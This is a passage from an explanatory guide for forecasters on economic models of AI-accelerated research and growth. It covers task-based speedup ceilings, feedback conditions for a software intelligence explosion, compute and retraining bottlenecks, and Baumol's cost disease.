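The usual error at this step is to treat a large speedup on one task as the speedup for the whole field. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does in minutes what once took laboratories months or years. But developing a drug takes many more steps after the protein's shape is known, most of them experimental. A forecast probably contains this error if it gives the size of the speedup on a task but not how much the field used to spend on that task.

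A related mistake is to treat an AI's test score as a share of research spending. The score is a share of tasks, and the two can differ. Benjamin Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do, and gives the example of PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI models tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench splits the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best model managed 21 percent of them. Models have improved quickly since, so a forecaster would need a current score. If the tasks a model could do made up 21 percent of the cost, the ceiling would be 1.6, but if they were quick tasks that made up only 5 percent, it would be 1.1.

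A student can make a few mistakes on an exam and still do well, but in research a single mistake can often spoil the result. If a project has 50 essential steps and AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, all 50 go right only 36 percent of the time. Researchers then have to spend time on a new task, checking the AI's work.

### Does a list of tasks miss better ideas?

Some economists see AI mainly as a better way to search for ideas. On this view, new ideas are combinations of old ones, and a model in which AI only speeds up some of today's tasks leaves out the chance that AI will also find better things to work on. Benjamin Jones concedes that his task model treats creative search very simply and can miss insights as a result.

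He also sets out the case for the search view in his talk at the San Francisco Fed, where he compares research to a long hallway of closed doors, most opening onto broom closets and a few onto palaces. As knowledge grows, each scientist can master a smaller part of it, so scientists mostly try doors near their own field. He cites a study that found that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier research, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s.

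An AI model trained on nearly everything people have written doesn't have to specialize in one area of research. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, started from the known stable materials and suggested about ten times as many new ones.

The task model can account for better search. Suppose a field spends half its budget on thinking and half on experiments, and AI makes thinking free but can't run experiments. At σ = 0.5, the speed-up is limited to fourfold because the experiments still have to be run. If AI also picks better experiments, so that each discovery needs half as many, research speeds up eightfold. If each discovery needs only 40 percent as many, it speeds up tenfold.

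AI can speed up research by better ranking which possible materials or drugs to test first. A longer list doesn't have this effect, since someone still has to test the candidates. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes earlier models in which AI ranks molecules or designs before costly testing, which reduces the cost and length of the search.

The evidence on whether AI improves the choice of research topics is mixed. After the release of AlphaFold2's predictions, basic research increased on proteins whose shapes had been unknown, compared with proteins whose shapes scientists already knew. That supports the view that AI can help scientists find neglected topics. But a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly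 5 percent. AI works best where data are plentiful, which may draw scientists towards topics that others have already studied. In drug research, AI has helped most with drugs of medium novelty and at companies with enough expertise to rule out false leads.

Theory doesn't settle the direction either. Joshua Gans models AI as a tool that fills gaps between known facts. In his models, limited AI makes scientists more cautious, and only very capable AI leads them to more novel questions.

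Bazzichi and colleagues find nearly the reverse in a model where companies choose how distant the ideas they combine should be. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first companies become more ambitious. But it helps their rivals too, and once AI does enough of the research, new products replace old ones so quickly that a radical invention is profitable only briefly. Under certain conditions, companies then go back to small improvements. Growth can still rise if these come often enough. The model combines research tasks with a σ of one, so experiments never impose a hard limit, and it is tested with simulations instead of data.

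In a chapter for a 2025 workshop on the economics of science, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe a "jagged frontier", where AI can be excellent at one research task and poor at a similar one. They stress that scientists still need expertise to use AI well. A scientist who can't tell a promising suggestion from a bad one has to test both, so the number of experiments doesn't fall.

The search view is therefore right that a fixed list of tasks can set the ceiling too low, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much higher it should be. A forecaster who expects AI to choose better experiments can model that as fewer experiments per discovery. The figure should come from the field's record of how often experiments succeeded before and after scientists adopted the tool.

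## Deciding whether faster research keeps accelerating

The speed-ups calculated so far fade, but research on AI itself might keep accelerating, because its discoveries produce better AI, which can do more research. A forecaster has to decide whether each round of improvement adds more than the one before or less.

### Two feedback loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate a technological loop from an economic one. In the technological loop, AI does research on software and chips, and the results let the same budget run more and better AI. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and a richer economy spends more on computers and research, which puts more AI to work.

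A company can set a better AI system to work on its successor almost immediately, but it takes years to get factories ready to make better chips (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Much of the debate therefore concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of computers.

Feedback from AI to AI research makes growth accelerate only if it is strong enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two co-authors of the paper of the same name. The note distinguishes two uses of "recursive self-improvement": some people mean any such feedback, and others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades, yet chip density kept doubling about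 every two years without speeding up. A forecast of runaway growth therefore needs an estimate of how strong the feedback is, not just evidence that AI now helps to build AI.

### The condition for runaway growth

Let X be any quantity that helps to produce its own growth, such as the amount of research AI can do, and set it to 1 today. The simplest model is

dX/dt = g × X^Φ

where g is today's growth rate and Φ (capital phi, not the φ of the idea production function) is the strength of the feedback. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, g × X^(Φ−1). At Φ = 1 it stays constant. Below 1 it falls as X rises, and above 1 every gain in X raises it further, which is explosive growth in the strict sense.

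Solving the equation gives

X = (1 − (Φ−1) × g × t)^(−1/(Φ−1))

If Φ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and X becomes infinite after 1/((Φ−1)g) years. With g at 5 percent, that takes 20 years at Φ = 2 and 40 years at Φ = 1.5. At Φ = 2, the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 20 years.

| Φ | X after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Infinite after |
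|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | Never |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 200 years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2.0 | Infinite | | 20 years |

After ten years, every row is between 1.6 and 2.0, so a decade of data could hardly distinguish growth that will keep accelerating from growth that will fade.

Φ follows from the idea production function. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and A measures how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with that software. Research input R is then proportional to A, and new ideas per year rise with A^(λ+φ). So Φ equals λ + φ, which is above 1 exactly when the long-run return to research, λ/(1−φ), is above 1. With a return of 1.5, doubling the number of AI researchers eventually makes software 2.8 times as good, which is more than enough to double research input again. With the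 economy-wide return of 0.32, it makes software only 1.25 times as good, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

### What an infinite result means

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Many processes grow exponentially at first and then level off, and accelerating growth can level off too. By the date when a model predicts an infinite value, some factor missing from the model must have slowed the growth.

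The limit could be on intelligence itself, chips, the methods used to build AI, or training data, and Ord warns that progress could stall well below the highest of these limits. The height of the limit greatly affects what AI could do afterwards but has little effect on when AI reaches it. At Φ = 2 and g = 5 percent, the model reaches a ceiling of 10 in year 18 and a ceiling of 100 less than two years later.

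An infinite value can also be harmless, depending on the measure. If an AI stops making mistakes on some kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100 percent.

### How much automation it would take

Davidson and colleagues apply the condition to a whole economy, which they model as a network of sectors where research in one makes research in others more productive. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Their condition depends only on the labour share, the return to research in each technology, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI has taken over.

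*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column by the same four economists about the paper, puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if AI takes over the same share everywhere. At 8 percent, long-run growth would double. A rough calculation using the returns from earlier sections gives nearly the same figures, even though they look surprisingly low.

Suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent and AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, effort in each sector rises by f percent. Each sector then adds to the number of AI workers that the economy can run.

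| Where effort rises by 1 percent | Eventual rise in the number of AI workers |
|---|---|
| Chip research, with a return of 5 | 5% |
| AI software research, with a return of 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Production of goods and services, which pays for more computers | 1% |
| All other research: 0.32% more TFP, divided by a labour share of 0.6 | 0.5% |
| Total | 7.7% |

The formula divides by the labour share because higher productivity also leads to more investment in buildings and machines. If AI does a share f of tasks, 1 percent more AI workers eventually lead to a further 7.7 × f percent increase in AI workers. Growth becomes self-sustaining when this second increase is as large as the first, at f = 1/7.7, or 13 percent. Below that threshold, each increase is smaller than the last, and growth settles at about 1/(1 − 7.7f) times its old rate. The growth rate doubles when AI does 6.5 percent of tasks,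 a slightly lower share than in the full model, and is more than ten times as high at 12 percent.

Chip research affects the result most. In this sum, automating it counts five times as much as automating the production of goods, while the column gives a ratio of about ten. Both put chip research ahead, but how far ahead is less certain. If the return to chip research were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 19 percent, and if AI did no chip research, it would be 37 percent. The return of 5 comes from decades of Moore's law, so it assumes that chips still have plenty of room to improve.

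If the feedback is only just above the threshold, output may take many decades to run away, as in the table's Φ = 1.1 row. Davidson and colleagues also simulate a much stronger case, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. They call this calibration back-of-the-envelope, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

### What bottlenecks do to the 13 percent

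The threshold depends on σ being 1. At that value, AI's tasks keep the same cost share however cheap they become, so a thousandfold rise in AI workers gives the same proportional boost whether it is the first such rise or the eleventh. When σ is below 1, AI's cost share shrinks as its tasks get cheaper, like the machines' share in the laboratory example, and the feedback weakens.

If AI did 13 percent of the work, at σ = 0.5 even an unlimited number of AI workers could raise output to at most 1/0.87² = 1.32 times its original level. Davidson and colleagues call this effect "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important.

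Even if tasks are essential, growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. At σ = 0.5, halving the share of tasks that people keep raises the ceiling on research fourfold. For research to grow by 10 percent a year, people's share would therefore have to shrink by about 5 percent a year, and for growth to accelerate, the share would have to shrink ever faster. A forecaster who thinks tasks are essential needs to project automation over time, because there is no longer a single threshold. The usual error at this step is to quote 13 percent without stating the σ behind it.

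### Measured returns in AI research

If AI did every task in software research, human work could no longer be a bottleneck, and the return to research would determine whether progress kept accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates this return for three areas. It measures progress by how much less computing AI needs for the same result, and research input by the number of papers published. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for continued acceleration.

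The estimates have wide ranges. For language models the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21, and for computer vision it is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, is 0.38 to 2.71. *Efficiency vs Capability* also lists an estimate of 0.83 from an earlier study of computer chess programs.

The next table shows what such returns would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. It assumes that λ = 1 and that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use.

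| Long-run return | Φ | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.80 | Halves after 2.6 years |
| 1.07 | 1.07 | Ten times as fast after 7.4 years |
| 1.26 | 1.21 | Ten times as fast after 2.4 years |
| 1.89 | 1.47 | Ten times as fast after 1.0 year |

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast in about 18 months. But a λ above 1 means researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, the opposite of the usual assumption. If λ is 1 and the return is unchanged, the same speed-up takes about 23 months.

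Flaws in the data could bias the estimates in either direction. Data on papers in one area miss ideas that came from another, such as a design feature of language models that came from computer vision. Software and computing power also grew together, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from larger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more with large amounts of computing than with small amounts. The return to research on a fixed stock of computers would then be lower than the historical return. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the return.

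### Limited computing for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, but a software explosion by definition holds the number of computers fixed. Whitfill and Wu show that if researchers can easily replace computing (σ above 1), growth still explodes when λ + φ is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, only the researchers' part of research input feeds back, so λ must be multiplied by their cost share.

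Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. That leaves one third for researchers and divides every estimate of the return by three, so 1.89 becomes 0.63, 1.26 becomes 0.42, and none exceeds 1. Their second method, which uses data on OpenAI, is less favourable even before this correction. It gives a return of about 0.96, because OpenAI's computing grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled.

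If σ is below 1, computing eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if φ were above 1, which would mean that human researchers alone were already on course for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. The cap could still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at σ = 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That is roughly the result if researchers and computing have equal weight. If computing has two thirds of the weight, the cap is under eightfold. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, it is only twofold.

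One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and some improvements need none. Another is that companies can learn from small tests, since researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for research to keep accelerating. If AI learns to run experiments at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many before it reaches the cap again, so it would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

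More efficient algorithms don't necessarily let researchers run more experiments either. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result makes both more powerful, but the number of full-sized experiments stays the same. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differ in whether they assume that experiments have to grow in this way. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing directly whether algorithms that work in small runs still work in large ones, although only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

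The stock of computers won't stay fixed for long. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that it has doubled every seven months since 2022. If AI took over all the research while OpenAI's computing kept growing 3.7-fold a year, software efficiency would eventually grow about sixfold a year instead of threefold. This assumes that σ is 1, the return is 0.96 and computing makes up two thirds of the cost. The speed-up would last only as long as companies kept adding computers.

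Data could be a bottleneck too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. AI companies increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at problems, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as it mostly can in AI research but often can't in biology.

### Time needed to retrain models

The equations assume that each gain feeds back into research immediately. But a company has to train a new model before it can use most gains, and a large training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software efficiency takes about 2.6 months, which is less than one such run, and the ninth takes about 16 days.

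Ord proves that this delay, which he calls the "generation time", rules out an infinite result unless it shrinks towards zero. If the time for one trip round the loop never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The generation time also has to fall quickly. Rounds of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on total less than two years, however many there are, but the total for rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on grows without limit.

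The objection doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. A quantity that adds its own square in each round grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four rounds. It would become infinite in the continuous model, but with rounds of fixed length it stays finite and still grows faster than any exponential. Even if AI's abilities only doubled in each round, they would grow 16-fold a year with three-month rounds and about 4,000-fold with one-month rounds.

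Companies can also shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, and by making training more efficient. Ord expects some delay to remain. In the path he finds plausible, growth accelerates while AI shortens the loop, holds at a fast but steady rate once the loop can't get shorter, and finally levels off near a ceiling. A projection can reflect this by letting growth accelerate only up to a stated maximum rate. A forecast that omits the maximum is easy to spot, because it has AI improving several times over in less time than it takes to train a model.

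### Cheaper and more capable researchers

All the returns above measure how much research a computer can do, and treat one better researcher as equal to several ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little impact on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this objection into a model that separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

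In this model, growth explodes only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit growth. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. AI never takes over every task, but the share left to people has to shrink fast enough for growth to explode.

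Each kind of progress has its own return, which must exceed 1 for that progress to keep accelerating. For efficiency, the paper estimates that the computing needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of the unrounded figures gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. The paper uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The number of tasks in METR's collection falls with length at a rate that lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do each time the horizon doubles. The paper attributes 46 percent of the trend to software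 and the rest to more computing. On those figures, software progress alone shrinks people's share of research by about two thirds a year. The return on capability is 3.45 at a σ of 0.61, and would be about 1.35 even at a σ of zero.

Both returns are uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Growth exploded in 49 percent of the paper's 200,000 draws of plausible inputs. That figure depends on input ranges chosen to span published estimates that disagree widely, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80 percent of the draws, and knowing its rate of progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

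The estimate for capability may be too generous. It assumes that METR's tasks, mostly well-defined software work, represent AI research, and that a task's length measures its difficulty. People may still be needed to choose research problems long after AI can finish a month-long coding project. Ord similarly argues that an AI could reach an infinite time horizon on such tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. The model also covers only the computing that runs AI researchers. Adding the computing they need for experiments could only lower the 49 percent.

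Chan and colleagues suggest that no number of mediocre researchers can do the work of one brilliant one. If so, gains in researchers' ability would strengthen the feedback behind accelerating research more than a count of AI workers would indicate, though existing data can't settle how much more.

### Choosing the feedback for a projection

For software research on a fixed stock of computers, a Φ somewhat below 1 is the better central choice. The returns of 1.2 to 1.9 are high enough for an explosion only if AI researchers can largely replace experiments, and even a σ of 1 brings them all below the threshold. But the case against an explosion is far from proved. METR finds no overwhelming evidence for bottlenecks in data, computing or experiments, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough to start one,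 but that newer systems are probably getting close.

A forecaster should therefore run a second case with Φ at about 1.2, a ceiling on software quality, and a maximum growth rate set by retraining time. The projection should also give chip research and investment their own returns, because they keep adding computers after the software loop has slowed. Their feedback takes years, so a projection in which new chips arrive as quickly as new software will show acceleration far too early.

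## Getting from faster research to a larger economy

Research speeds up field by field, but most of what people buy depends on much more than the fields that speed up. Even if software research keeps accelerating, other people gain only as much as better software is worth to them. A forecaster therefore has to convert gains in some tasks into a gain for the whole economy, and many large estimates shrink at this step.

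### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the main reason in 1967. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, its products get cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on things that improve slowly, including many services. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. Agriculture, for example, has become far more productive, and its share of GDP has fallen towards zero. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

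Suppose an industry takes a tenth of all spending and research makes it ten times as productive. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between its products and everything else is 0.5, and workers can change jobs, total output rises by 15 percent. The industry's share of spending falls to 3.4 percent, so a second tenfold improvement adds only 5 percent.

The usual error is to multiply the 10 percent share by the 900 percent gain, which gives a 90 percent rise in output. That rule works only for small improvements. A forecast that applies today's share of spending to a gain of several hundred percent probably contains this error.

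Computers seem to follow Baumol's pattern. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, despite an enormous rise in computing power. They read the fall as a sign that σ is below one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same share rose in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper fast.

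Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 for the whole economy. One review of many studies estimates the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because firms that face high wages can also hand whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

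### How much past growth came from automation

The March 2026 draft of their paper uses a task model to explain US growth since 1950. Every industry has a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting the seed. Inventions add new ways to do the old tasks, so farmers once tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. As with the nurse's $3 chart entry, the switch to a machine adds nothing in itself, and TFP rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people:

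TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. To find the other two numbers, Jones and Tonetti work out how quickly machines took over tasks. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so people lost about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks each year.

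Workers who lose some tasks can put more hours into the others. At σ = 0.3, this effect alone raises labour's productivity by 1.7/(1−0.3) = 2.4 percent a year. Labour's productivity on their measure grew by 2.3 percent, so growth common to all tasks is about −0.1 percent. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people, since −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is roughly 1.2.

The measured improvement in people is small partly because official statisticians remove the effect of more schooling before they calculate TFP. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay today than in 1950.

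They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks that machines already did would have become ever cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have added less and less. Annual TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point lower than the actual 1.2 percent, a reduction of 87 percent before rounding. Over the whole period, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of more than doubling.

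The 87 percent of TFP growth attributed to automation combines the effect of better machines with the effect of their spread to new tasks. Research made the machines better, so its contribution is not limited to the other 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti give zero as another correct answer for automation's share, since the moment of switching a task to machines adds nothing. They compare the problem to asking how much growth came from new firms. The answer is very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, and a great deal if it counts as new forever.

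### An automation history from a chatbot

There are no official statistics on the share of tasks that machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti considered paying research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, ChatGPT listed at least 100 essential tasks, which had to exist in 1950 and be doable by a person. It then estimated how far each task was automated in each decade, and the economists averaged these estimates, weighting every task equally.

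They call this measurement "heroic", and their January 2026 draft carried a disclaimer that the use of ChatGPT was the "weak link" in the results. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and automation explains almost none of the growth. It wouldn't take a huge mistake to halve the rate. If 33 percent of tasks were automated in 1950, the true figure for 2023 would only have to be 64 percent instead of 81.

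The result also depends on σ. Freezing automation in 1950 removes at least 57 percent of TFP growth at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5. The higher figure would mean that TFP had fallen for 73 years. The estimate has also changed between drafts. The January estimate was that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared. The summary of a February seminar in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed around half of past growth to automation, and by March the figure was 87 percent.

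Even with the automation rate halved, machines improved faster than people in every industry studied except software. A forecaster can therefore reasonably assume that past growth relied on machines spreading to new tasks, but shouldn't build a projection that depends on the exact figure of 87 percent.

### What perfect automation of some tasks adds

Suppose that AI does some set of tasks infinitely well, and that buyers now spend a share s of their money on those tasks. When σ is below one, the unlimited tasks stop holding output back, but the others still do. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

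(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US output, so at σ = 0.5, perfect free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all the thinking work a remote employee could do, which they put at a third of output. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives 1.5^0.43, a gain of 19 percent, which they round down to 18.

These figures hold the inputs to every other task fixed. They assume, for example, that an accountant replaced by AI does no other work and that the building he worked in stays empty. If all the inputs that AI frees move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1/(1−s) times as many inputs as before. Multiplying the formula by this factor changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ) and raises the gain from automating a third of output to 78 percent.

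| σ | Perfect software, other inputs fixed | Perfect software, freed inputs move | A third of output, other inputs fixed | A third of output, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

The 125 percent gain at σ = 0.5 is the 2.25-fold ceiling from Benjamin Jones's laboratory, where money also moved to the remaining tasks.

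Which column applies depends on how long inputs have to move. Few accountants could become electricians within a year, but over a generation most will retire and younger people will train for something else. If half the freed inputs move, the gain at σ = 0.3 is 49 percent. Spread over 20 years, the gain with fixed inputs adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and the gain if all the freed inputs move adds about 2.9.

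Conversable Economist cites a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by just 19 percent, and uses it to argue that the effects on growth will be modest for a decade or two. The figure matches the fixed-input formula at σ = 0.2. If the freed inputs moved to other tasks, GDP would rise by 138 percent with the same σ, a much larger gain, though it could still take decades.

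### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth year by year, in a model where workers do move between tasks. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They set the return to research at 1/3, close to the economy-wide estimate from Bloom and colleagues, and σ at 0.3.

Charles Jones, who presented updated figures in May 2026, considers two scenarios. In the first, the historical trend continues and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap has been 9.5 points a year.

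| | March 2026 draft | May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| History continues: growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| History continues: income per person in 2060, compared with 2% growth | 1.13 times | 1.15 times |
| Like computers: growth in 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Like computers: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Like computers: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Like computers: income per person in 2040, compared with 2% growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

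The dates in the fast case are misleading if taken literally, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, which the actual US economy didn't have. The years 2030 and 2040 are better read as 10 and 20 years after machines everywhere start to improve the way computers do.

In the March draft's fast case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, about 40 years after the start. The simple feedback equation from the previous section puts this growth explosion at 23 years. It takes longer in the draft because people still do some of the tasks. If history continues, feedback falls just short of the threshold for an explosion, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year.

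The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed population growth and strength of the feedback. It assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year forever. If population grew by 0.3 percent a year, as the US labour force is expected to, the same formula would give 5.7 percent, and with a constant population it would give zero. Reducing the feedback slightly, from 0.95 to 0.90, would cut the figure from 19 percent to 9 percent.

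### Three ways the process could end

Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, or running a kindergarten class. If people must always do some of them, machine work eventually becomes so cheap that almost all income goes to labour. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the simulation sets at 0.5 percent a year. Output by then is far higher than today, but Baumol's disease limits its further growth.

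If machines eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of capital and growth explodes. Between these cases, the share of tasks that people do could keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, yet the economy can still look normal. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, but the falling price of machine work lowers it. The two effects can balance, with about a third of income going to capital and two thirds to labour even when people do very few tasks. Growth can be steady or explosive, depending on how strong the feedback is.

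If historical trends continue, output follows nearly the same path for about 75 years in all three cases. If the share of tasks left to people falls by 1.7 percent a year, it would take until about 2130 to drop from 19 percent to 3 percent, the share that is never automated in the simulation. Faster automation would get it there sooner. Several decades of good growth would therefore be little evidence that the last tasks can be automated.

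Some critics consider the exercise backward-looking. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all machine tasks together, whereas in practice companies have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't include AI that improves itself, and it has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey was discussing the January draft, but the March version has the same structure.

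The objection about targeted research is serious. If machines improve fastest at the scarcest tasks, the human share shrinks faster than in the past, when much research went into tasks that machines already did well. But high wages have always given inventors a reason to replace scarce workers, so the historical data already include some of this effect. A forecaster can test the objection by raising the rate at which machines take over tasks while keeping σ unchanged.

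### When machines can build more machines

The case for much faster growth begins with the exception Trammell and Korinek identified, an economy whose machines run without workers and build more machines. Doubling the number of machines would then double output, and a fixed share of that output would buy more machines.

Full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth by itself, because growth also depends on what the machines cost. If a fully automated economy invests 20 percent of its output, needs machines worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5 percent of them to wear each year, it grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent a year with the same investment and wear, it would need each $1 of machines to produce $1.75 of output a year instead of $0.40.

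Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that machine workers could be cheap enough to produce explosive growth, which they, like Potlogea and Ho, define as growth above 30 percent a year. They calculate that hardware equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computing the human brain does and the price of AI chips in 2023. In their model, which leaves out technological progress, growth reaches 30 percent a year if the economy invests at least 20 percent of its output, as many rich countries do.

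Their condition implies that growth before subtracting wear is proportional to the investment rate and to the cost of a machine worker raised to the power −0.7. The table assumes an investment rate of 20 percent, and its last column subtracts an illustrative 10 percent a year for wear.

| Cost of a machine that replaces one worker | Annual growth before wear | After 10% wear |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 65% | 55% |
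| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $40,000 | 15% | 5% |
| $150,000 | 6% | Machines wear out faster than the economy replaces them |

The $150,000 row is plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure assumes that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, but the higher estimates they cite are ten times as large, and they concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if those estimates are right. But they expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of a machine worker to a sixteenth within a decade. The brain may also use computation inefficiently, and companies can copy their best AI system for every job, which they can't do with their best employee.

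New ideas would add to this growth. If machines also did the research, growth would keep accelerating even at the low economy-wide return, as long as doubling everything people can build raised output by at least 60 percent.

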